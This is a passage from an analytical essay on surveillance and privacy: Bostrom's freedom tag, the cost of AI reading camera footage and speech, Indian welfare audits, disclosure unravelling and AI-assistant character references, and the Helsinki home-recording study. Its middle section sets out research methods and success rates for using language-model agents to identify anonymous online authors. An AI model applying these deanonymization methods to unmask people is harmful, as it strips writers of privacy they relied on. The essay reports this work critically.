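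But the reply makes villages sound kinder than they were. Some people did much more of the watching than others. Schafer quotes the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu code that requires men to keep the women of their families dependent "day and night". Villagers could also remember a family's disgrace, or its caste, for generations.

The fable in the title of Schafer's essay is about how hard it was to start again. A jackal falls into a vat of indigo dye, and the other animals, who don't recognise him, accept him as their king. He banishes all the other jackals because they might know what he is. One day he hears a pack howling and can't stop himself from howling back, and a tiger kills him for the deception. Schafer suspects that a Western version would have let the jackal get away with it.

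So villagers had less equality and forgot less than the reply implies. But there was a limit on who could know a villager's history. Most people who knew it also had to live beside her, and a stranger five hundred miles away couldn't buy a record of it.

### Two cases for recording everyone

Villagers at least knew who was watching them, but Devdutt Pattanaik complains that the modern state hides. His 2018 *Economic Times* essay, *How technology has turned the State into an all-powerful God*, describes the nation state as a secular version of the Abrahamic God, with a constitution for its commandments and a prime minister for its prophet. The state needs paperwork to become all-knowing, so "you are not alive unless the state registers your birth".

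Pattanaik sets out the argument for Aadhaar, India's identity number, which is that a state can't help the poor if it doesn't know who is poor. He objects that the same state was weakening the Right to Information Act and letting political parties keep their donors secret. India's Supreme Court struck down the anonymous donation scheme in 2024. His political objection doesn't depend on his history of religion, which is shaky. He credits the idea of God's omniscience to Greek thinkers of 1,500 years ago, but Psalm 139, which describes it at length, is far older.

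The science-fiction writer David Brin had already proposed a remedy in a 1998 book, also called *The Transparent Society*. He argued that cameras would spread whether or not people wanted them, so people could only choose who looked through them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any street camera and those in police headquarters. Street crime is rare in both cities, but residents can catch a violent officer only in the second.

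The forum essay *The Transparent Society* goes further than Brin and proposes making nearly everything visible. It argues that people would trade more and trust each other more if they could check what others own and do, and that they would also prevent disasters that governments miss. For example, if someone published a way to make a deadly virus with ordinary laboratory equipment, biotech workers could see which colleague had read about it and gone into the lab at three in the morning.

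A commenter under the essay predicts that such a plan would "get implemented exactly halfway". Ordinary lives would become visible, while people at the top would cite reasons such as national security to keep theirs hidden. He compares them to police officers whose body cameras fail at the wrong moment. Brin's defenders answer that one-way watching already happens, so the priority should be watching officials. That is a good argument for opening up police stations and ministries, but not for opening up everyone else's life.

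Equal access to pictures also doesn't give people equal power. Another commenter asks how much it helps to watch the police "when they still have all the guns". Openness can cause problems even among equals. In an example the discussion credits to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, if a voter can prove how she voted, someone can pay her for her vote or punish her for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" has the narrower purpose of stopping mass murder. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his scenarios, anybody can build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

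Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million in that world would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The materials would be too common to restrict, so the police would have to stop these people before they acted.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation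 needs them. AI and human supervisors check on the officers.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost $140 per person per year. He assumes the $140 rather than estimating what the equipment and staff would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1% of world GDP only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, and about 1.2% at market exchange rates. Either figure is small compared with the loss of a civilisation, and Bostrom thinks the savings from reducing ordinary crime could cover it.

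The main objection is that a tyrant could take over the system. Bostrom accepts the danger and calls a version kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before it can operate, but leaves open whether that would work. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presses the objection but grants that Bostrom is offering one reason for surveillance rather than an overall verdict. In a forum thread on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reader commenting on a draft had warned that people would report the panopticon as a recommendation. The published paper says it "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

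False alarms are another difficulty. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000, it will accuse about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing that many innocent people for each plotter, but only after attackers had ruined a few great cities. The tag has an advantage over preventive jailing, because a false alarm might lead only to an awkward conversation with an officer.

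To stop an attack, someone has to monitor the feed as it arrives, so Bostrom's system could erase most of the footage an hour later. His scenario, however, sets no date for deletion. He also suggests that society might drift most of the way to full surveillance without any emergency, because each new kind of monitoring is convenient. That society would face the risk of tyranny without having decided that any threat justified it.

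### What each image leads people to demand

A delivery driver learns that a doorbell camera has stored a measurement of her face. If she thinks of Chitragupta or the recording angels, she will probably demand accuracy and ask whether the camera has confused her with somebody else. If she thinks of Big Brother or the panopticon, she will want secrecy, so she will cover her face or get the householder to point the camera elsewhere. She will ask for a hearing if she thinks of Kafka, so that she can see the profile and have someone correct it. If she thinks of Brin, she will want equal access, including a list of everyone who has looked her up. If she thinks of Bostrom's freedom tag, she might decide that no safeguard is good enough and that the feature should be abolished.

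She can't have all of these at once. A more accurate profile may need more pictures of her, which leaves her less secrecy. If the householder's clip has expired, she can't use it at a hearing to prove that she delivered the parcel. Equal access would let her look up her own profile, but it would also let a violent ex-husband find out which streets she works on.

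## How AI turns stored data into a readable record

Until recently, nobody knew what was in most recordings, whereas Chitragupta knows everything in his register. Watching one security camera around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time jobs. Watching all of the roughly 100 million cameras in America this way would take some 440 million people, more than the country's population. Guards could watch several screens at once or skip through quiet hours, but people mostly looked at footage only after a crime, when they already knew the place and time.

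Earlier software could search typed text, but only for words the searcher had thought of. A search of company email for "resign" would miss "I've had it with this place". Most speech and pictures couldn't be searched until a person had transcribed or labelled them. AI models can now transcribe and label them, summarise records, search by meaning and link records to one person.

### From a recording to a judgement

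Suppose an employer has a recording of an hour-long meeting. Speech-recognition software transcribes it, producing about 9,000 words at a normal speaking pace, and labels the voices speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on. It can identify the speakers from the calendar invitation, stored voice samples, or remarks such as "Thanks, Priya". A model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A manager who searches for who was unhappy about the new client can then find a complaint that contains neither "unhappy" nor "client". A model can also write a half-page summary and answer questions that call for a judgement, such as whether Priya is likely to quit.

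Each step uses the output of the previous step. When the manager reads that Priya may quit, that prediction may have been based only on a summary of a transcript, and perhaps nobody has listened to the recording of the meeting.

A camera's video can go through similar steps. Software takes a still frame, and a model describes it: a woman in a red coat, carrying a parcel, at 2.02 pm. A face measurement or number plate links that frame to others, and with enough cameras the links show her route. The model might then infer that she visits a clinic every Tuesday. Fifty words for every ten seconds of video add up to less than a gigabyte of text a year, so the camera's owner could delete the video after a month, as promised, and still keep a written account of everyone who walked past.

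### What the reading costs

Patel estimates the cost of using AI to process images from every camera in America in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, which he wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance. He assumes that a model processes one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras. He counts each frame as 1,000 tokens (the small units into which models divide text and images) and says a fairly good open model costs 10 cents per million input tokens.

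At that rate a camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens. The cost is about $315 per camera and $31.5 billion for all of them, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

This estimate leaves out the cost of what the model writes. If output tokens cost about four times as much as input tokens, as they often do, a fifty-word description of every frame would add around $85 per camera. Checking one frame every ten seconds could also miss two men handing over a bag and walking off, and checking every second would multiply the cost by ten. But many cameras point at empty car parks for most of the day, and simple motion detection could skip those hours at almost no cost.

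Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. If the cost of reading camera footage fell as fast, the $31.5 billion would shrink to $2.4 billion after one year and $187 million after two.

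The cost will probably fall more slowly than this. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a particular score drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition brings the price down. Models could already describe street scenes several years ago, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. None of the five tests involved watching video, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on a somewhat different set of tests. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article notes that using AI also means paying for retries and for a person to sign off on the result, and expects those costs to fall much more slowly.

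But even if Patel's total fell only 4.7-fold a year, it would be about $65 million after four years, which a government could easily afford. The remaining obstacles would be mostly legal and practical, because the government would still have to get the video from the many households, shops and city agencies that own it.

Speech is far cheaper to read than video. In 2007, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues used recorders worn by university students to estimate that people speak about 16,000 words a day. That is 5.8 million words a year, or about 7.8 million tokens, which would cost 78 cents to read at Patel's price.

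Someone would first have to record the speech, perhaps with a wearable device, and transcribe it. In 2023, OpenAI began selling transcription with its Whisper model for 0.6 cents a minute. Saying 16,000 words a day takes nearly two hours, so transcribing a year of one person's speech would have cost about $230. OpenAI had also released Whisper for free, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for little more than the cost of electricity.

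Following a suspect used to be much more expensive. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated that a team of American officers secretly tailing someone by car cost about $275 an hour, or $185,000 for four weeks. A GPS tracker on the car over the same period cost about 36 cents an hour. Reading one of Patel's cameras costs less than 4 cents an hour. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Bankston and Soltani priced collecting information, while Patel priced only reading pictures that other people had already paid to collect. But at $275 an hour, police needed a good reason to follow one person rather than another, and they couldn't follow everyone.

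### Naming the authors of old posts

The time needed to identify someone also protected people who posted online under made-up names. A skilled investigator could often work out who they were, but few were worth the hours of work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It identified 226 users (67%) correctly, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

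The researchers then built a system for larger searches. A model extracts personal details from someone's posts, and embeddings narrow thousands of possible matches to a shortlist. Stronger models choose the likeliest match and rate their confidence in it, so that an attacker can discard weak guesses. The system looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45.1% of them at a setting where 99% of its guesses were right. An older statistical method, first used to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

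Starting a new account may not help. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into two sets separated by a year, and the system matched a third of the users at the same 99% accuracy. People who post more are easier to match. In a test that used only film discussions, where 90% of the system's guesses were right, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

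Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people, since someone who links to her LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, then tested 15 model set-ups on them. The best five named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so a company can't stop people from misusing them by closing their accounts.

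Wen and Li also studied 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since there was no answer key. But the people behind the synthetic interviews all had web pages about themselves, which probably explains much of the gap. In the same Anthropic collection, Lermen and colleagues' agent apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Scientists who describe their published work may be easier to identify than a bus driver who describes his shifts, because a search engine can find the published work.

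Removing names from a text gives only limited protection against identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Swapping in false details worked better, halving average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

Writing style can also identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested this on chatbot prompts. An attacker could match at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in the SWE-Chat collection, but for only about 10% of users in WildChat. The attack had a 10% false acceptance rate, meaning it would wrongly accept one in ten texts by somebody else. That is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist of possible authors, but not to accuse anyone.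 Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, warn that style can identify speakers in transcripts of meetings and phone calls, even after software has disguised their voices. They had AI rewrite blog posts and reviews to hide the author's style, which cut the scores of identification software by 60–70%.

Rewriting can protect what someone publishes next, but not a post from 2014 that strangers have already copied. Its author may have judged the risk correctly at the time, but the methods for identifying her have since improved.

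### Auditing India's rural jobs scheme

India is introducing machine reading into its rural employment scheme, with officials making the final decision on anything the AI flags. The law behind the scheme took effect in July 2026 and entitles every rural household to 125 days of paid manual work a year. Hindustan Times reports that the AI will also analyse trends. The scheme will also monitor village works with drone and satellite images, according to Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి పనులపై ఏఐ* (2026), a Telugu news report. Officials hope this will stop the fake attendance rolls and false measurements that occurred under the previous scheme.

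In June the rural development ministry launched an "AI-enabled" portal for its internal audits. IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to strengthen transparency* (2026) explains that auditors' records used to be scattered, which made recurring faults hard to notice. The portal puts planning, findings and replies in one place. The ministry said little about what the AI does, and much of the benefit may come simply from having the files together.

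Within two months, officials suspected fraud in the attendance records, which depend on photographs of workers' faces. An official app should accept these photographs only within 50 metres of the worksite. In August officials reported about 256,000 duplicate photographs in the state of Rajasthan, 205,000 of them from Jaisalmer district, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). They suspected that someone had cloned the app to get round its checks. People had reportedly uploaded old photographs to mark absent labourers as present, and wages went straight into bank accounts. Five teams of inspectors visited the villages, and in most areas they found neither workers nor finished work. In November an opposition politician, Jairam Ramesh, alleged similar fraud in two districts of Uttar Pradesh, according to webindia123's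 *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026).

Software is good at finding duplicates among hundreds of thousands of photographs, although the officials didn't credit AI with finding these. An attendance record can be false even if it is complete and searchable. A duplicate photograph is a reason for suspicion, but the inspectors had to go to the villages to find out whether anyone had done the work.

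Software could also flag the photograph of a labourer who really did dig the ditch. Kaushal's warning applies to her: "You cannot cross-examine an algorithm's reasoning" as you could an official's. He asks for an enforceable right to a plain-language explanation and a real review by a person. In November the ministry issued guidelines for an ombudsperson in each district to hear complaints about attendance rolls and wages, according to Prokerala's *Centre issues new Ombudsperson guidelines to strengthen accountability under VB-G RAM G* (2026). The labourer could complain to the ombudsperson, who could help her only by finding out why the software had flagged the photograph.

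### How machine readings go wrong

Speech recognition software can mishear "I can't recommend them" as "I can recommend them" because the two sound almost the same. The transcript then looks normal, and so does any summary based on it. The software can also invent words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found made-up phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings transcribed with Whisper in 2023. Newer systems may do better, but at that rate, a company with 10,000 recorded calls would have about 100 transcripts containing something nobody said.

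False matches can outnumber correct ones when few of the people in a search have a true match, as false alarms would in Bostrom's scheme for catching plotters. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of a system's guesses that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match in the data. Among those people, T is the share the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of people without a true match whom the system wrongly matches to someone.

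Suppose a company wants to know which of 10,000 anonymous accounts its staff wrote, and they wrote 100. Its system links half of those 100 to the right employee and none to the wrong one, so T is 50% and M is zero. It also wrongly links 1% of the outsiders' accounts to an employee. The company gets 50 correct names and 99 false ones, so about two-thirds of its accusations are wrong.

A stricter system would make fewer false identifications but also miss more authors. Lermen and colleagues report that their system could still identify about 9% of matchable users with 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By their own formula, that precision would require the system to make no more than about one false identification per million people without a match. They tested it on 5,000 such people, far too few to show an error rate that low.

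A model's stated confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy for some systems and a poor one for others, so someone who trusts one model's ratings could be misled by another's. Wen and Li had models rate their confidence in each name. In the six strongest set-ups, 89–97% of the names rated "high" or "very high" were correct. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its rating was "very high" and only 44% when it was "high". For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the accuracy of names rated "very high" fell from 99% to 55% without web search.

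A summary can also mislead when every word in it is accurate. An AI might summarize the office worker's sour remark about a client on a recorded call as "expressed frustration with the client". The summary might leave out that the client had phoned her at midnight three times that week, or that everyone on the call laughed. Her colleagues would know this, but a new manager who searches the company's files five years later would not.

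## Why voluntary disclosure can become compulsory in practice

A manager who searches old call summaries reads about his staff without asking them. But people also hand over records of themselves because they expect to gain from it. A careful driver lets her insurer track how hard she brakes in return for a discount. Nobody makes her do it, and at first nobody thinks worse of drivers who refuse. Economists model how offers like this can end up putting pressure on everyone. In a process they call unravelling, people with good records disclose them until not disclosing counts against those who remain.

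### How silence comes to count against people

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman imagined a man selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He can't lie, because they will count the apples later, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best by stating the true number, even if it is low and even if he has no competitors.

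Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the salesman would withhold a fact only if it were very unfavourable.

The same reasoning also applies to people. Suppose job applicants have reliability scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each applicant knows her score and can prove it for free. Employers value an applicant at her score if she shows it, and otherwise at the average score of everyone who stays silent.

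Before anyone discloses, that average is 50, so everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. The people who are still silent now score between 0 and 50 and average 25, so everyone above 25 gains by disclosing too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after six rounds fewer than 2% of applicants are silent. An applicant with a score of 30 would have preferred the whole thing never to start, because silence was once worth 50 to her. By the end it is worth less than 1, so she shows her 30. (Grossman's buyers don't need the rounds, because they work through the whole chain in their heads.)

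Disclosure usually involves some effort, fees or embarrassment, a burden we can call c and measure in the same points as the scores. An applicant at the cutoff score t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. She gets t − c if she discloses and t/2, the average score of everyone between 0 and t, if she stays silent.

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Applicants below 20 stay silent if disclosure costs 10, but only those below 2 do if it costs 1. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses. So a technology that cut the cost from 10 to 1 would shrink the silent group from a fifth of applicants to a fiftieth, even if attitudes to privacy stayed the same.

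Most applicants lose from this, even though each makes the best choice open to her. If disclosure costs 10 points, only applicants who score above 60 end up better off than when employers valued everyone at 50. Those between 20 and 60 disclose and end up worse off, and those below 20 fall from 50 to 10. Six in ten applicants therefore lose, and disclosure costs an average of 8 points across all applicants.

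Boyan Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and that a government should if anything subsidise sales made without it. He warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can lie. The applicant example is biased in its own way because it counts only how employers divide a fixed amount of approval. If employers used the scores to avoid hiring unreliable crane operators, the disclosure might be worthwhile.

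### An assistant that vouches for its user

In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the legal scholar Scott Peppet saw the model as a practical threat to privacy. He imagined a "personal prospectus", in which a person gathers verified records from her bank, employers, doctors and the courts and opens them to others with a click. A loan applicant who says she earns $100,000 would link the lender to her employer's computer, which would confirm the figure.

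Peppet saw advantages in this. John Smith could show that the debts in a background check belonged to another John Smith. But the prospectus also weakens the usual remedy for data collection, which is to give people control over their data. If a rental applicant is the only person who can unlock her records, a landlord can ask her to unlock them and wonder why if she refuses.

One of Peppet's students faced this problem at job interviews, where another woman was telling every employer that she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt that she had to say something similar or have her silence held against her. Convicted criminals would have to enrol in an iris-scanning system that a company was installing in the Mexican city of León. The company expected the same kind of pressure to make everybody else volunteer, and one of its executives said that "opting out actually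 puts more of a flag on you".

Peppet's prospectus contains records that some institution already keeps. Steven Veld (2026), a researcher on AI strategy and governance, extends the argument to character in *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. He credits the premise to Dan Hendrycks and Devin Kim. Veld notes that people already connect AI assistants to their email, medical records and bank accounts because this makes the assistants more useful, and that some also wear devices that record their whole day. An assistant with that much access could attest that its user is reliable at work, honest about money and loyal to her friends, and she might need only to press a button to request this reference.

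Veld gives two reasons why the logic of unravelling hasn't already led people to disclose everything. A good reference takes effort to produce, and receivers can't trust it because applicants embellish. Credit scores and car trackers are exceptions because they take little effort to produce and are hard to fake. AI could make disclosure just as easy and credible in the rest of life. He expects this to begin with small things, such as a contractor's AI assistant confirming the contractor's claims about past projects, or a dating app checking that a user's self-description is accurate. People with glowing references would show them, and others would follow until a missing reference looked suspicious.

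In the model, this is a fall in c. Machine reading is getting cheaper, but the price of producing a report is only part of c. If a woman would give up 10 points to stop an employer from seeing a judgement based on her drinking and her private political conversations, her c is still 10 when the report is free. Veld recognises this discomfort and thinks it might give way "surprisingly quickly", which may be right, though cheaper computing wouldn't be the reason.

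### Drivers, borrowers and Zhima users

Veld offers three precedents, and they support him to different degrees.

The first is car insurance. He writes that more than 21 million American drivers share driving data with their insurers, for discounts of up to 40%. Peppet reported in 2011 that Progressive's tracking programme had about 10,000 customers and offered up to 25% off. The practice has clearly spread, but the two driver counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the second covers only one insurer. The discounts are advertised maximums (some insurers were already offering up to 60% when Peppet wrote), so they are a poor guide to what a typical driver saves.

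The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so Veld's 21 million is fewer than one in ten. Disclosure is easy here, the data is hard to fake, and insurers have actuaries to assess it. If unravelling were going to finish anywhere, it should be here, yet after more than fifteen years most drivers still don't share their data. One likely reason is that an insurer doesn't have to treat a driver who withholds her data as the worst on the road. It knows her age, car, address and claims history, and if it charged her as though she were the worst, a rival could offer her a better price. Unravelling may just be slow, though, and new cars with built-in trackers could speed it up.

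Credit scores are a better example of how a missing record can count against someone. Veld writes that no American law requires a FICO score, the most common kind, but that doing without one means losing access to housing, credit and employment. This is too strong, because some landlords accept a bigger deposit or a guarantor, and some lenders look at other evidence of income. Employers need an applicant's permission to check her credit, and they generally see a report without the score.

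The credit score is also a poor example of opting in, because lenders routinely send repayment records to the credit bureaus and a borrower doesn't decide each month whether to disclose. She can avoid having a score only by avoiding formal borrowing. People who are new to the country or have just turned eighteen also have little or no credit history, and lenders often turn them down. Lenders can therefore penalise people for a missing record even when they know that many of them have nothing to hide.

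Zhima Credit, which the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2015, is closer to what Veld has in mind. Users choose to join, and a high score gets them benefits such as priority for loans and access to a dating site. Veld says the platform claims more than 700 million authenticated users. Even if that is accurate, the figure counts people who have confirmed their identity, and some of them may never have shown their score to anyone. People have commonly used the score to rent things, such as bicycles, without leaving a deposit. Someone who doesn't want to use her score can pay the refundable deposit instead, which is a known and fairly low cost for keeping the score private.

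Veld says the Chinese government sidelined Zhima because it wanted to control the infrastructure itself, which was probably part of the reason. But when China's central bank declined in 2017 to license Ant and seven other companies as personal credit bureaus, an official also complained that the companies had a conflict of interest because they would be scoring people they did business with. A company that sells an AI assistant and also writes references for its customers would have the same conflict.

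### Where the chain stops

In the model, everyone draws the right conclusion from silence, but real people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which senders held private information and chose whether to share it with receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding helped them because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. The senders' guesses about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

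In the applicant example, suppose disclosure is free, but an applicant is equally likely to meet an employer who naively assumes silent applicants score 50 or one who works out their true average. Then everyone who scores below 33 does better by staying silent.

Several studies that Peppet describes found mixed results in real markets. On eBay's car auctions, where photographs are cheap to post and easy to check later, sellers post them, and buyers take a missing photograph as a bad sign. But before an American law made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings consistently had labels and fattier ones didn't. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but they couldn't tell the mediocre ones from the worst.

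Norms can also stop the chain of disclosure. When American colleges made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an admissions test, the best scorers sent theirs in. But in a study of about 3,000 applicants, women and Black applicants were more likely than others to withhold respectable scores. The researchers suggested that many in these groups considered the test unfair and had developed an informal norm against submitting scores.

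Peppet doubts that any of this will protect people for long. He argues that shoppers may be naive about silence but insurers aren't, so companies can make consumers disclose more easily than consumers can make companies disclose. Jin and colleagues found a lack of suspicion among receivers who got no repeated feedback, which fits his argument. A bank can see whether thousands of silent borrowers repay their loans and adjust, while someone going on a first date has far less to learn from. On this evidence, AI references would put pressure on borrowers and tenants of large landlords to disclose well before they affected friendships.

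Another limit is that some people stay silent because they have nothing they could disclose. Peppet notes that if a seller might not know how many oranges are in his crate, the buyer can't take his silence as an admission that the crate is short. He didn't expect this to protect many people, because an insurer, for example, knows that a driver knows how she drives. An AI reference is different because some people won't have an assistant that could write one.

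Suppose one applicant in ten has no assistant, and so no report to show whatever her score would be, and employers can't tell her from someone hiding a bad report. Even if disclosure is free for everyone else, the chain stops at a score of about 24. The people who stay silent are then those with no assistant, who average 50, and everyone else below 24, who average 12. Their combined average is 24, so nobody in the second group gains by disclosing. If only one applicant in a hundred has nothing to show, the chain continues down to about 9. People who refuse to disclose on principle have the same effect, provided that their scores are no worse than anyone else's. A fairly small number of them can protect many others who stay silent, but that protection shrinks as assistants become universal.

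An assistant's reference may be unreliable, because a user could work with the assistant all day and switch it off before going to the pub. Veld expects such selective use to get harder as people come to rely on their assistants, and he thinks receivers will give more weight to references based on fuller access. An assistant could even state how many of a user's waking hours it had observed, and people with nothing to hide would then show off that figure too.

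But Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back. An employer can't easily find out that an applicant has a second phone, or that she complains about her boss only in the kitchen. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows his best few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Today, an employer who would never read forty references can hardly blame an applicant for sending two. If software can read all forty, the applicant loses that excuse, but the software still can't read anything the assistant didn't hear.

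The assistant's maker also has a reason to keep its references generous, because customers will move to a rival if they are harsh. But if every reference is kind, employers will stop believing them. Human referees have the same problem, which has left many letters of recommendation close to worthless. An independent auditor might help. References that answer one narrow question, such as whether someone finished the projects on her CV, might also help, because employers can check some of those answers.

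Finally, the model works only if everyone agrees on what counts as good. Buyers all prefer more apples, and insurers all prefer drivers who don't crash, but people don't judge character on a single scale like that. A report that a man never refuses extra work might please an employer but worry a woman considering marrying him. If she doesn't know which of his traits he would be ashamed of, she can infer very little from his silence. This seems a more serious obstacle to Veld's forecast than any technical one, at least outside work and money.

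### Forbidding the question or the use of the answer

Veld argues that privacy law can restrain governments and businesses that watch people without consent, but "cannot stop individuals from opting in". This is true of laws that rely on consent, and Peppet had made the same criticism of privacy scholarship fifteen years earlier. A rule that requires informed consent to data collection does not protect someone who gives it because she would lose the flat if she refused.

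Bans on asking work little better. American employers may not ask applicants about disabilities before offering them a job, but applicants with the favourable answer can still volunteer it, which puts pressure on the rest to disclose too. Peppet quotes the economist Robert Frank, who argued that a ban on questions about marriage and children would work only if it also stopped candidates from volunteering the information. Regulators do forbid banks to publish their inspection reports, because customers would otherwise flee any bank that kept quiet. But a general ban on people describing themselves would be absurd and, in the United States, unconstitutional.

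Peppet puts more hope in laws that let people disclose what they like but forbid the recipient to act on it. His best example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which generally bars American health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover, and applies similar rules to employers. A woman with a clean genetic test can still show it to her health insurer, but she gains nothing by it, so her neighbour loses nothing by keeping his private. The law removes the reward for disclosure, which was the source of the pressure on everyone else. The act doesn't cover life insurance, where the incentive remains unless a state has removed it.

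So Veld's claim is true as he words it, but his conclusion that "Unraveling can therefore happen anywhere" doesn't follow. A legislature could bar landlords from considering AI character references, much as it bars health insurers from considering genes. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some social scoring, including by private companies, when a score based on someone's behaviour in one setting leads to worse treatment in an unrelated one.

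Such laws are hard to pass because they disadvantage people who would benefit from disclosure. Peppet expected the supporters of disclosure to include "the powerful, educated, and affluent", and Congress considered the genetic law for more than a decade. Its supporters could at least argue that nobody chooses their genes, which isn't true of a history of missed deadlines. Legislatures have moved faster when the monitoring was easy to picture. California, New York and Connecticut restricted car-rental companies' use of tracking devices soon after the first customers complained, and several states banned employers from requiring microchip implants before any had tried to.

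A ban on using certain information is easier to enforce against some receivers than others. Insurers set prices for large numbers of people by formula, and a regulator can check the formula for a forbidden input, but a manager choosing between two applicants may not know how much a glowing reference influenced him. Receivers can also use a substitute for the forbidden fact. Peppet describes colleges that promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. Students who need aid are less likely to apply under binding early-decision schemes, because they want to compare offers, so a college can save money by admitting more early applicants without asking about family income.

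No regulator will be present when a woman asks her new boyfriend why his AI assistant won't vouch for him. What happens next will depend on whether she thinks the question is reasonable.

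## How people get used to being recorded and to recording others

What people find reasonable depends partly on what they are used to. The Helsinki Privacy Experiment, described in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012), is the closest test of how people get used to constant recording. The researchers recorded volunteers in their homes for months and repeatedly asked them how they felt about it.

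### Twelve people in Helsinki

The researchers installed cameras and microphones in ten homes and logged what the residents did on their computers, phones, televisions and DVD players. Of the twelve participants, most were in their twenties and half were students, according to CNN. They filled in a questionnaire every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

According to Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the recording annoyed, worried or angered all but one of the twelve participants, but on a standard scale it did no harm comparable to depression or alcoholism. Their reactions levelled off after about three months, and ten of them eventually said they had got used to the lack of privacy.

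But eleven of the twelve had changed how they lived. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors, and others did it somewhere else. Participants particularly disliked the cameras filming them naked or having sex. To the researchers' surprise, the computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras did, and some started going to internet cafés to search the web.

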